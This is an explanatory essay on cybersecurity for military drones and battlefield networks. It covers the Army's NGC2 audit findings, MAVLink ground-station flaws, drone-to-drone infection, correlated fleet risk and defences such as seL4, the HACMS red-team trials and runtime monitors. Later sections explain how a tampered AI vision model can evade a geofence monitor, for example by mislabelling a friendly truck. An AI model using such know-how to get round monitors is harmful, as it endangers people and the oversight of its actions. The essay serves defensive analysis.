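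*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports the memo's finding that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. An attacker who stole one soldier's login would therefore have had wide access from the start. The system also kept no log of what users did, so investigators would have struggled to find out what the attacker had seen or changed.

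The memo's other main finding was that the platform ran third-party applications the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities. Three more had over 200 vulnerabilities each that still needed assessment, so those counts may include many false alarms. But each application was a possible way in for attackers, and the memo warned that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access" to the platform.

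Chiulli blamed haste as well as code, describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process" in the memo, which is quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The memo also listed insider threats, outside attacks and data leaks among the dangers. Stone's account does not mention any break-in.

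Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the company had dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may be true, but it does not answer the criticism of the whole system, which included Palantir's software.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the Army and the vendor rank the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). In an early October interview, he told Stone that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Garciga did not go through the memo's findings one by one in these statements, so it is unclear whether the Army had restricted each user's access or started keeping logs.

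By the summer of 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). After an exercise in the Mojave Desert that summer, Joe Welch, who oversees the programme, said that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. The Army had also excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. If officials apply them consistently, these rules would address the memo's complaint about unassessed code.

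During recent tests, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found. The incident suggests that the Army can now detect some suspicious software and stop it from spreading, but it is weaker evidence that the Army can detect a soldier, or someone using a soldier's login, who quietly reads files.

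The Army has also made logging in easier. Soldiers wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles had to enter long passwords repeatedly, so commanders asked for a version that needs only one login, with further checks running in the background. This makes the system quicker to use in battle, but an enemy who captures a tablet after that login may have longer to use it.

All this evidence comes from officials who want the programme to succeed. *Army Modernization* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, is the closest thing to an outside check, but it dealt with schedule and cost. It notes that the Army's own report on a test in early 2026 left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, so any flaw that remains in the common software could spread to those units.

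### From one drone to its ground station

Attackers can also start from a drone and work back towards the people who control it. Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations in the MAVLink format. Early research concentrated on outsiders who interfere with this traffic. *Vulnerability Analysis of the MAVLink Protocol* (Marty, 2014), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, demonstrated three exploits against this link. The exploits compromised its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

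The security researcher Nick Aleks studied attacks in the opposite direction, from a drone to the software that communicates with it. He examined six free programs that control drones or pass messages to and from them, including the ground station programs QGroundControl and Mission Planner. Aleks (2026) reports 14 findings and traces them all to the same mistake about trust. A ground station has to read whatever a drone sends, and its programmers may assume that a drone under its command will send only well-formed reports, but an attacker who controls the drone can send malformed ones.

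Two of the flaws let an infected drone run the attacker's code on the operator's computer. Aleks considers that computer a more valuable target than the drone because it holds the mission data, runs a full operating system and may command many aircraft. An attacker who controls it can send orders to the rest of the fleet. Encryption and sender checks would not necessarily stop such an attack, because the infected drone is a genuine member of the fleet and holds the right keys.

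An infected drone can also attack its neighbours directly. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, describes this as another part of Aleks's work and explains that drones in a group already communicate and trust each other to some extent. Swarm software needs some of that trust, because drones cannot divide up an area if each ignores the others' reports.

Hobbyists showed years ago how one flaw can expose many drones. James Halliday's Virus-Copter, which won a 2012 drone contest in San Francisco, infected a competing drone over a wireless link, took control of it and sent it to infect the others, Boing Boing (2012) reported. The competitors were flying the same $300 model, so an attack that worked on one drone was likely to work on the next. Skyjack, a drone that hijacked others, followed a year later. It sent messages to disconnect the target's owner and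 could then take the owner's place because the target did not check who was controlling it, according to Davanian, Massacci and Allodi (2017), in *Diversity*.

These demonstrations prove that an attack can spread from drone to drone, but a $300 toy that accepts commands from anyone is an easy target. Aleks's findings are closer to military practice. They concern MAVLink, which is used by PX4, the free autopilot on which Auterion's products are based. Both military and industrial users rely on PX4 and its communication software, according to a conference abstract from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Aleks's summary does not name any military product, identify the affected versions, or say whether their developers have fixed the flaws.

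To use such an attack in a war, an enemy would first have to infect a drone that the unit keeps flying. A captured drone would be useful only if the enemy could impersonate it with another transmitter or get it back into service. The infected drone must then connect to a station that runs a vulnerable program. An attacker has less time to do this when a unit flies single-use attack drones than when its reconnaissance drones fly every day. Operators can reduce the damage by assigning only a few drones to each station, though this requires more stations and people.

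### Why shared code changes the odds

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and attackers have a 5 per cent chance of compromising each one in a year. The 5 per cent is invented, and probably nobody outside an armed force knows the real figure. On average, the army loses 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 drones a year. If the drones share their flaws, this average stays the same, but the risk of a very large loss is higher.

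If all the drones run identical software and one exploit works on every one of them, the army has a 95 per cent chance of losing none in a given year and a 5 per cent chance of losing all 1,000. If each drone can only fail separately, for example because an attacker has to guess a different password for each, the yearly loss stays close to 50. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

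√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

A loss of more than 100 drones is over seven standard deviations above the average and has a probability of less than one in a billion.

An army could also divide its fleet among ten versions of the software, with 100 drones on each and no flaws in common. Attackers would compromise all ten in the same year with probability 0.05^10, or about one in 10 trillion. But the chance that they compromise at least one version is

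1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

| Software on the 1,000 drones | Average yearly loss | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing more than 100 | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared version | 50 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent versions | 50 | 40% | 9% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Every drone independent | 50 | Almost certain | Less than 1 in a billion | Effectively zero |

An army that can replace 100 drones but could not fight if it lost its whole fleet should prefer the ten versions. However, ten versions make secrets easier to steal. If every version carries the same list of targets, an attacker can read it by breaking into any one of them, so the yearly chance of a leak rises from 5 per cent with one version to 40 per cent with ten.

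Ten versions also cost more to maintain. A supplier that spreads the same security team across all ten will test each less thoroughly. If that doubles each version's yearly chance of compromise to 10 per cent, the average loss rises to 100 drones and the chance of losing at least one version rises to 65 per cent, though losing the whole fleet remains extremely unlikely.

The versions also have to be independent, which is difficult when drone makers build on the same free software. If all ten use the same MAVLink library, and attackers have a 1 per cent chance a year of finding a flaw in it that works everywhere, the yearly chance of losing the whole fleet is about 1 per cent again. An army that buys from ten suppliers may therefore have much less variety in its software than it appears to.

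The 5 per cent chance of losing every identical drone is probably an overestimate for a real fleet, because some drones will be switched off or out of reach, and others will run an older version that lacks the flaw. These differences offer some protection, but an army should not rely on them, because older versions also have flaws that newer ones have fixed.

One cheaper kind of variety is to give each drone its own keys and passwords, so that stealing one set does not expose the rest, even if the code is identical. Davanian and colleagues proposed diversity as a low-cost defence against drone takeover. Diversity works best against an attacker who depends on every drone being the same, and does little against one who can send each version its own malicious update.

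Armies also have good reasons to share code, since units need to exchange data and a fix for one version protects everyone who installs it. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard describes a balance between different designs, which limit the damage from one flaw, and common standards, which let systems work together.

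The US Army has recently moved towards common software. It spent about a year testing two versions of NGC2, one from Anduril and one from Lockheed Martin, with different divisions. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer and assigned Lockheed to implement Anduril's product, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). This should make it easier for divisions to share information and for the Army to check one product properly. But a serious flaw in that layer could affect every division that uses it. In the Mojave exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Such maps would also help if the software failed everywhere at once.

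### Does autonomy make weapons easier to hack?

Klincewicz (2015) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* that armies should never deploy autonomous weapons because hackers will be able to take them over. He is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believes such weapons could behave better than soldiers because they feel no anger or exhaustion and can follow the laws of war exactly.

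To follow those laws, Klincewicz says, a weapon must work out which facts matter in a particular situation. Philosophers call this the frame problem, and he explains it with a story by Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too and explodes. Engineers then build a second robot that considers the side effects of its actions. When the bomb goes off, this robot is still working out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A weapon would similarly either act rashly or think for too long. It would also need to represent the world well enough to tell a civilian from a fighter in disguise.

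Klincewicz expects that any software that lets a weapon act ethically will be enormously complex. Complex programs tend to have more bugs, which create vulnerabilities that attackers can use to take control. He concludes that this software also exposes the weapon to hijacking. He finds the same conflict in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which requires autonomous weapons both to avoid unintended attacks and to resist tampering.

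Klincewicz's claim that more complex software has more bugs is well supported, and more bugs make it more likely that an attacker will find one the defender has missed. His argument that these bugs will lead to hijacking is weaker. The famous failures he cites, such as the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket, were accidents. Besides a bug, a hijacker would need access, authority and a way to keep control during the mission. Klincewicz's evidence doesn't justify his certainty that such weapons "will be hacked and hijacked" if anyone deploys them.

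His moral conclusion also assumes that hacked weapons would do much more harm than soldiers who break the laws of war. He acknowledges in a note that this assumption needs a more rigorous, quantitative defence. The comparison depends on how often each happens and how much harm it does, and there are no good figures for hijacked weapons.

Klincewicz did not explicitly consider machine learning, and AI has since developed in that direction. A modern vision model stores most of its complexity in its weights, which a fairly small program multiplies and adds in the same way for every image. A more capable model can therefore work with little extra code, so it need not introduce many more traditional bugs, though it does have other weaknesses, such as adversarial examples. A Shrike also does not have to solve the frame problem, because its pilot chooses the target.

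Vignard points out that one vulnerability may exist in every weapon of a class. This was already true of older weapons, but she says autonomy may delay the discovery of a flaw because operators are further from the machine and interact with it less. AI also sometimes finds good solutions that no human would expect. Operators who get used to surprising behaviour lose one way of noticing that something is wrong, whether the cause is a fault or an attacker.

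She also writes that if an autonomous weapon turned on civilians or its own side, commanders might ground every weapon of the same class until they knew whether the cause was a fault, a human mistake or an attack. German drones have already been grounded. An attacker could therefore put a whole fleet out of use by visibly compromising a few aircraft, which is a much smaller task than reaching them all. This may be the most useful point in her paper for a military planner.

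### Pilots, soldiers and disconnected weapons

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that crewed aircraft also depend on software. No modern air force can avoid the risks that come with computers. Olejnik reports that the US Department of Defense disclosed in 2021 that it had identified cybersecurity risks in the B-2 bomber, a missile warning system, a tactical radio and a guided missile. He also cites a 2018 report in which the GAO found that weapons tests had routinely uncovered serious vulnerabilities, including some that would have let an adversary take full control of the system.

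This reply weakens Klincewicz's case for a total ban, since he compares hackable machines mainly with disobedient humans, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal. A crew may notice that the aircraft is heading for the wrong place and can sometimes override the computer, although they can't do much if the flight controls themselves fail. Bombers are also far less numerous than small drones. One exploit could affect more aircraft in an army that buys 50,000 drones with the same software than in an air force with a few dozen bombers.

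A hostile state can also bribe, blackmail or deceive people. Soldiers also sometimes commit crimes without any enemy involvement, a weakness Arkin wants to remove. But recruiting 1,000 pilots would take 1,000 separate approaches, any of which a pilot might report, while copying an exploit to the 1,000th drone may take almost no extra work. In the earlier calculation, betrayal by individual soldiers is closer to the case of independent failures, and identical software is closer to the case in which everything fails together.

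People do not always fail independently, however. One corrupt or deceived commander can send a false order to thousands of soldiers, most of whom will probably obey it. Soldiers can still question an order that looks clearly wrong, while a drone checks only what its programmers told it to check. An attacker may also get into the software through a disloyal insider, such as a programmer hired under a false name, so replacing soldiers with machines moves some of this risk to the supplier's staff.

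Another reply is that an autonomous weapon can fly without a connection. Klincewicz accepts that this would make hijacking difficult or even impossible. But he objects that such a weapon would resemble an artillery shell that chooses its own target, and would suit only stable, predictable battlefields such as open desert or sea. He also worries that nobody would clearly be responsible if it killed innocent people.

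Part of his objection does not apply to the Shrike, because it works alone only in its final approach. During that time other drones cannot infect it, though any flaw already on board remains.

Vignard worries about weapons that spend a long time out of contact. Their operators cannot tell whether the weapons are still working properly, and may be unable to repair a newly discovered flaw or call them back. Her example is Heartbleed, a bug that existed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. A drone that flies for 20 minutes can get a fix before its next mission, while one that waits at sea for months might not. Disconnection therefore reduces exposure most for short flights that start from a well-protected base. Designers can lower the risk further by isolating programs from one another and using verified software.

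### What has happened to real drones

Few cases of interference with military drones are public, and the best-known ones show less than people often claim. Klincewicz, citing a 2009 Wall Street Journal report, writes that militants in Iraq regularly intercepted and recorded video from American Predator drones. The militants could see what the Americans were watching and might have used this to avoid them.

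This was a breach of confidentiality on the data link. The case shows that an enemy with modest technical skills can benefit from a basic omission in an expensive weapon. It does not show that the militants found a flaw in the flight software or could steer a Predator, because someone with a suitable receiver can record an unprotected video signal without sending anything to the aircraft. An attacker who only wants information can skip most of the stages a hijacker has to complete.

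In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone. Klincewicz calls hacking by a foreign intelligence service one possibility, but says nobody knows what happened. A technical failure, jamming or spoofing could also have brought the drone down. The case is therefore better evidence that even advanced drones fall into enemy hands than that anyone has taken over a military drone by exploiting its code, for which it is poor evidence.

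Evidence of sabotage through the supply chain is even less certain. Olejnik quotes a report by the US Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, that mentions "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion". The wording leaves open whether these were attacks. Armed forces have strong reasons to keep a successful attack secret, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened.

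Stuxnet, a malicious program found in 2010, is the clearest example of hostile code causing physical damage. Vignard recalls that it destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site by making them spin out of control. Its makers completed every stage from foothold to effect on many similar machines that ran the same control software. But the centrifuges stood in one building and did the same job every day. Anyone who tried this against a drone fleet would have to reach aircraft that are spread across many places, are often switched off, receive new software frequently and may last for only one flight.

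## Designing software so that a flaw stays contained

A supplier that cannot remove every flaw from a drone's software can still limit what an attacker gains from those that remain. Good design can keep the attacker out or confine the intrusion to one program. It can also protect control of the weapon, keep an attack from spreading to other drones, and restrict what a hijacked drone can do. These measures make the system slower, more expensive or less convenient to use, and they do little against a harmful order that looks legitimate.

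### Memory-safe languages

Many attackers first get into a system through memory errors, such as when a mission file with too many waypoints overwrites neighbouring memory. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent these errors in ordinary code. The compiler rejects unsafe code or adds a check to each memory access, so the same file causes an error message or, at worst, a crash.

Parsers, the code that reads incoming data, benefit most from being rewritten. DARPA attributes nearly 80 per cent of the entries in a major public list of vulnerabilities to components such as parsers. The agency funds tools for building safer parsers, so it has an interest in a high figure. Even so, a supplier that can afford to rewrite only part of its code should probably start with the parsers for mission files and radio messages.

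The main difficulty is rewriting existing software. In DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, Boeing engineers rewrote much of an unmanned helicopter's software in Ivory, a memory-safe language from the company Galois. According to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), they first had to simplify the old program, for example by fixing the size of every data structure in advance. Ivory also forbids null pointers, which are empty memory addresses that often cause crashes, but the flight computer's operating system expected them in places, so the engineers passed the number zero instead. Workarounds like this at the boundary between safe and unsafe code can let errors back in.

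Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as a hard-coded exception that lets someone skip a login check. A flight program that stops safely at an error can still bring the drone down, so designers have to plan how the program recovers.

### Separating flight control from cameras and AI models

An attacker who controls one program can usually use everything that program can reach. A drone's video software is a likely place to start, because it is large and often includes much borrowed code. Designers can keep the video software in its own memory and let it send the rest of the drone only a few kinds of message, such as the position of a target. Under the principle of least privilege, the software has no access to the motors or to the keys that protect the operator's commands.

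In April 2017 the avionics company Rockwell Collins demonstrated on a small quadcopter how containing a flaw limits the damage. Attackers entered the camera software over Wi-Fi. In an unprotected version that contained a suitable flaw, they reached memory outside the camera's partition, replaced the cryptographic keys and shut out the real ground station. They then flew the drone away and landed it in "hostile territory". In the protected version they found only blank memory. They crashed the camera software by running a program that copies itself endlessly, but the operator kept control of the drone and restarted the camera within seconds.

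Designers can also put the two functions on separate computers, as Skynode S does with its flight controller and mission computer. The separation helps little if the flight controller acts on every message from the mission computer. Partitions on a single computer save weight and power, but they depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. The Linux kernel has millions of lines of code, and one serious flaw in it can let an attacker out of a partition.

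In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing how many partitions to make. More partitions isolate faults better, but the programs spend more time exchanging messages and the engineers have more to redesign. Boeing also had to replace the helicopter's mission processor, which lacked the hardware features that strong isolation requires. A better processor adds little to the price of a helicopter, but the expense could matter for a $2,000 drone.

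### Authenticated commands and separate keys

To stop an attacker with a radio from commanding a drone, the designer gives the drone and its ground station a shared secret key. For each command, the station calculates a short code from the key, the command and a counter that rises every time. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. A random guess at a 64-bit code succeeds about once in 18 billion billion tries. The drone should check the code before it reads the rest of the message, so that an outsider's malformed message never reaches the parser.

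The counter prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine "land" command and resends it later. Designers can easily get this protection wrong. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the HACMS red team, mentions a replay attack that people found by hand and that the laboratory's checking tool could also find.

Boeing's helicopter had no such check on its ground stations until Boeing added one, partly because of the red team's first assessment. A small add-on between the station and its radio attached the codes, so the station's program didn't have to change. Another component then limited what each genuine station could do. The NATO standard that the helicopter uses has five levels of access, from receiving sensor data second-hand to full control including take-off and landing, and only one station may fly the aircraft while many others watch.

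Giving each vehicle its own key limits what an enemy can do with a stolen one. If 50,000 drones share a key, an enemy who extracts it from one wreck can issue valid commands to all of them, whereas a key unique to the crashed drone would work only on that drone. Headquarters can calculate each drone's key from a master secret and the drone's serial number, so it doesn't have to store 50,000 keys. But the master secret then needs stronger protection than anything else, and each ground station should receive only the keys for its own drones.

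This makes it slower to lend a drone to another unit, because the key has to go with it. Swarms are harder still, because giving each pair of drones in a swarm of 50 its own key takes 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 keys. One group key is simpler, but a single captured drone exposes the whole group, so the unit should change the key for every mission.

Authentication cannot protect a drone from an attacker who controls its ground station, because the attacker's commands carry valid codes and the drone cannot distinguish them from the operator's. Authentication also does not stop jamming.

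### What the seL4 proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write an exact description of what a program should do, called a specification, and then prove mathematically that the code never does anything the specification does not allow. The proof covers all of the program's possible inputs, while testers can try only some of them. A separate program checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example for drones is seL4, a very small kernel, or microkernel. A program running on it can use something only if it holds a capability, a token that names the thing and lists what the holder may do with it. For instance, a camera program cannot stop the flight program without a capability for it. Researchers proved that the kernel's code follows its specification. They also proved that no program can gain more authority than the designer's access policy allows, or alter data that the policy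 puts off limits. With a stricter configuration, no program can read another's secrets either, with some exceptions.

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took far more work than writing it. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards reported in *The HACMS program* (2017) that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. The kernel took two person-years to design and write, and the proof took another 11, not counting nine spent improving the tools. At that rate, proving the 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software would have taken about 96 person-years. Other verified programs needed less proof per line, but the estimate explains why HACMS proved the kernel and used less laborious methods for most of the rest.

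Verified code can still be fast. The verified kernel seL4 took 227 processor cycles to send a standard message between programs, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

The proof also rests on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. It assumes that the hardware works correctly, that about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of start-up code contain no errors, and that devices such as cameras and network cards do not write directly to memory they should not touch. A malicious camera might do so unless the hardware restricts it or somebody verifies the software that controls it. The secrecy proof excludes timing, so a program may still learn something from how long another takes.

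Researchers who tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, found bugs in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware, but none in the proved part.

### The helicopter trials

The HACMS helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, about 10 metres long and just over two tonnes. It can fly itself, but a safety pilot usually sits on board and can override the computer. Klein and colleagues report that in 2013 a red team attacked the original version and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere.

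HACMS assumed that attackers knew everything about the vehicle, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. A state that has stolen this information from the supplier would be in the same position. The red team, led by Draper Laboratory, had six weeks with the original vehicles and their documents. In one attack, the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control.

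The engineers then rebuilt the software in stages. They first ran the helicopter's old mission software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This alone added no security, because everything still shared one partition. They then split the software into parts, leaving the camera and data-recording programs on Linux in their own partitions and rewriting the more critical parts in Ivory. Boeing engineers who were not specialists in formal methods did most of the work.

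In tests during the programme's second phase, the red team again had the source code and six weeks. It also received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, simulating a successful attack on the camera software, and could run any program there. It failed to break in by radio, and from inside the partition it could not reach the rest of the system or disturb the vehicle's flight. When it attacked the quadcopter in the air, it wrecked the vision program, but the drone kept flying.

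A final demonstration in Arizona on 9 February 2017 involved two attacks from inside the supply and maintenance chain. In one, a tiny computer plugged into the helicopter's USB socket posed as a keyboard and repeatedly typed a command to put the camera away. This ended the mission on the original software, but on the new version the malicious program stayed in the data recorder's partition.

The other attack passed false data through a legitimate channel. In one mode, the helicopter circles whatever point its camera is pointed at. Boeing altered the camera software to report a point on a mountain outside the permitted area. The helicopter headed there until a geofence, a program that checks position and speed against a boundary, made it circle inside the area. The safety pilot did not touch the controls during the flight.

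### Proved, tested and assumed

Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved three properties of the quadcopter's software in the first phase. The software was memory-safe. It dropped every message that lacked valid authentication or had the wrong format. Every valid message that reached the drone would eventually reach its motor controller, although jamming could keep a message from reaching the drone.

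The proof for the helicopter covered less of the system. It established the kernel's isolation, and Ivory ruled out memory errors in code written in that language. But the argument that these pieces made the whole aircraft secure remained informal, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. The flight computer kept its existing commercial operating system, and the innermost part of its control program stayed in the old C code. Fisher and colleagues also list a verified program for detecting when the helicopter is on the ground. Rockwell Collins explains that Boeing tested this program only in simulation, because a fault near the ground would have been too dangerous.

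Draper Laboratory credited the developers with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. One of the aircraft could violate its geofence because the specification did not exactly match what the designers intended. Weaknesses also remained in communications security, much of which the programme had excluded. Non-expert users sometimes overestimated what the tools guaranteed.

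These findings show that some of the publicity was overstated. After hackers failed to take over the protected quadcopter at the DEF CON security conference, *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, a report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described the quadcopter's software as "unhackable". The red team's failure to escape a partition in six weeks is good evidence that the partition is secure, but it is little evidence that the radio link and ground station are secure or that the specification is free of errors.

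### Use since the trials

According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, an American defence law later directed the Defense Department to study the HACMS methods. Adoption has been slow, and the projects that followed have often protected old software rather than proving it correct. *The seL4 Microkernel*, a 2024 paper on ground vehicle electronics, warns that seL4 leaves many functions to other programs, and that proving those programs correct too can be prohibitively expensive. The company DornerWorks therefore ran existing software in virtual machines on top of seL4.

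Collins Aerospace (2025) did the same with software that lets several drones share a surveillance mission. The software ran unmodified on the seL4 kernel, which controlled everything that went in and out. The team tested it on real computers connected to a simulation, not in flight. This may be the most relevant result for a supplier like Auterion, because it suggests that swarm software can be isolated without being rewritten.

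The most prominent current project is a retrofit of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced that the US Air Force would add formal-methods tools to it, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025) described the work as a demonstration. The retrofit is part of a programme that has projects in each of the armed services and at NASA and will measure how much time, money and expertise the methods require (DARPA, *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*). Each project lasts about 24 months, so one that started in June 2025 would finish in mid-2027. Until then, the evidence on what the methods require comes mostly from research projects.

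Reapers are expensive aircraft that stay in service for years. A maker of cheap strike drones that changes its software every week would have to repeat part of any proof after each change. It could reduce that work by building on a kernel that others have already verified and rarely changing the few programs that enforce its limits.

### Why a neural network is different

The seL4 proof compares code with an exact specification, and nobody can write such a specification for "find the vehicles in this picture". The labelled training pictures give the right answer for some images but no rule for the rest. Engineers can prove that the program running the model multiplies and adds correctly, but that proof would still hold if an attacker changed the model's weights.

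Narrower proofs are possible. In the simple linear model described earlier, changing each of 10,000 pixels by at most 0.02 can move the score by at most 2.0, so a picture that scores +3 will still count as a vehicle after any such change. This proof does not show that the picture contains a vehicle, and it does not cover a printed patch, which changes fewer pixels by much more.

Proofs of this kind get harder as models grow. Many networks contain units that switch on or off depending on the input, and 1,000 such units can have up to 2^1,000 combinations of on and off, a number with 302 digits. Verification tools avoid checking every combination by calculating limits on each layer's output. Those limits tend to get looser from layer to layer, until the tool can no longer rule out a wrong answer even where none exists.

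Designers can instead put a small program, called a runtime monitor, between the AI model and the flight controller. The monitor checks each requested movement against limits on position, height and speed, which engineers can write down exactly and verify, so it doesn't need to process images. The model must have no other route to the flight controller, and the monitor must run in its own partition with its own source of position data. The system must also accept only signed updates, so that an attacker can't replace the monitor.

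### A forbidden manoeuvre and a permitted one

Suppose a drone is flying towards the edge of its permitted area, 250 metres away, and there is a town beyond the edge. An attacker has altered the vision model, which now reports a target in the town, 400 metres ahead of the drone, and sends a command to fly there. The monitor finds that the destination is outside the boundary and blocks the command.

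The attacker might have the model request small course corrections instead, without ever naming a point in the town. The monitor therefore also calculates, many times a second, how much room the drone needs to stop:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs

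30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 5) = 15 + 90 = 105 metres

When the edge is 105 metres away, the monitor overrides the model, brakes and holds the drone inside the area.

The calculated stopping distance will be wrong if the numbers behind it are wrong. If a heavy load reduces the real deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 165 metres to stop and ends up 60 metres into the airspace over the town. The HACMS red team made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. Proving the monitor's code correct would not have revealed the error, because the code matched its specification.

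Suppose the altered model labels a friendly supply truck as an enemy vehicle. The truck is 300 metres away, well inside the permitted area. The requested point, height and speed are all within the limits, and the operator has already authorised an attack on the vehicle labelled as an enemy. The monitor approves every movement, and the drone hits the truck. The monitor could have blocked the attack only by identifying the object, which would require another vision model that nobody can fully verify either.

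The Little Bird trial had the same limitation. The geofence kept the helicopter inside its area, but the false camera data still took it away from where its operator wanted it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the HACMS guarantee on commands covered only malformed messages. The paper also describes an attack that threatens systems relying on either the HACMS approach or runtime monitoring alone.

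Tighter limits can catch some of these cases. The monitor can hold a list of friendly positions and forbid attacks near them, or require heat-sensor readings to match the camera image. But a captured drone would reveal the list, and if commanders forbid attacks within 500 metres of every friendly unit, enemy vehicles can shelter there. A person who checks the picture before each attack can notice the truck, unless the hacker has also altered the picture.

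A Shrike has no satellite navigation that a monitor could use to locate it during its final approach, and spoofed signals could mislead a monitor that did rely on satellite navigation. The monitor could use a clock instead. At an assumed 20 metres per second, the drone covers its maximum locking distance of 800 metres in 40 seconds, so a separate circuit could disarm the warhead after 50 seconds. This would limit how far a drone with a faulty model could fly while armed, but it would also waste some drones slowed by a headwind.

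### Writing the same program more than once

Designers can also have separate teams write the same program and run every version on each drone, instead of dividing the versions among the fleet. The drone compares the results during flight. If one of three versions gives a different result from the other two, the drone follows the majority. An attacker then has to make two versions fail in the same way with the same input.

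The benefit depends on how independent the versions are. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million tests. The versions were generally reliable, but they failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

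Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that two versions each fail on 0.1 per cent of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.001 × 0.001, or one input in a million. Now suppose that all the failures fall among the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, where each version fails 10 per cent of the time. Each still fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs overall, but both fail on

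0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

Knight and Leveson measured accidental failures on random inputs. An attacker with the stolen code can search for the hard inputs, so the problem may be worse in an attack. Separate teams also share any mistake in the specification.

Three full versions of a drone's software would cost roughly three times as much to write and would need more computing power on board. Making the monitor different from the software it checks is usually cheaper. A separate team can write the monitor from its own specification, with as little shared code as possible, and have it read a different sensor. The monitor also does a much simpler job, so it has fewer hard cases to get wrong.

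### The stop command and its dilemma

An owner whose drones are misbehaving will want a command that stops them all, but an attacker who obtains that command can ground the fleet without finding a flaw in the flight software. In *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow*, Paganini reports that June Andronick, one of the seL4 researchers, described a simple version of this danger, in which a commercial drone accepts a malicious ground station's order to stop its flight software and drops from the sky.

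The damage depends partly on what the stop command does. Cutting the motors may be right for an armed drone over an empty field, but not over a crowd. A safer command disarms the weapon and makes the drone land or return. A monitor can also reject any order to switch off the flight program while the drone is in the air. But a flight program altered by an attacker might ignore an order to land, so the stop command should go to a separate circuit that the program cannot override.

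The owner can give the stop command its own key and require two officers to approve its use. These measures make theft harder but also delay the response to an emergency. Limiting how many drones the command can stop per hour has the same drawback. At 20 drones an hour, an attacker needs 50 hours to ground a fleet of 1,000, but so does an owner who finds a dangerous fault in the whole fleet.

A drone that has lost its radio link to jamming cannot receive a stop command. Designers could make it stop whenever it fails to receive regular permission to continue, but an enemy could then stop it with a jammer. That would defeat the purpose of a drone like the Shrike, which is built to finish its attack without a link.

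An expiring permission can disable a drone without a link in flight. Before take-off, the unit loads a code that lets the drone operate for, say, 48 hours. A stolen or captured drone stops working when the code expires, unless the enemy can reset its clock or remove the check. However, a unit that loses contact with headquarters for three days also loses the use of its drones. Commanders could issue longer permissions to units that expect to be cut off, but captured drones would then stay usable for longer.

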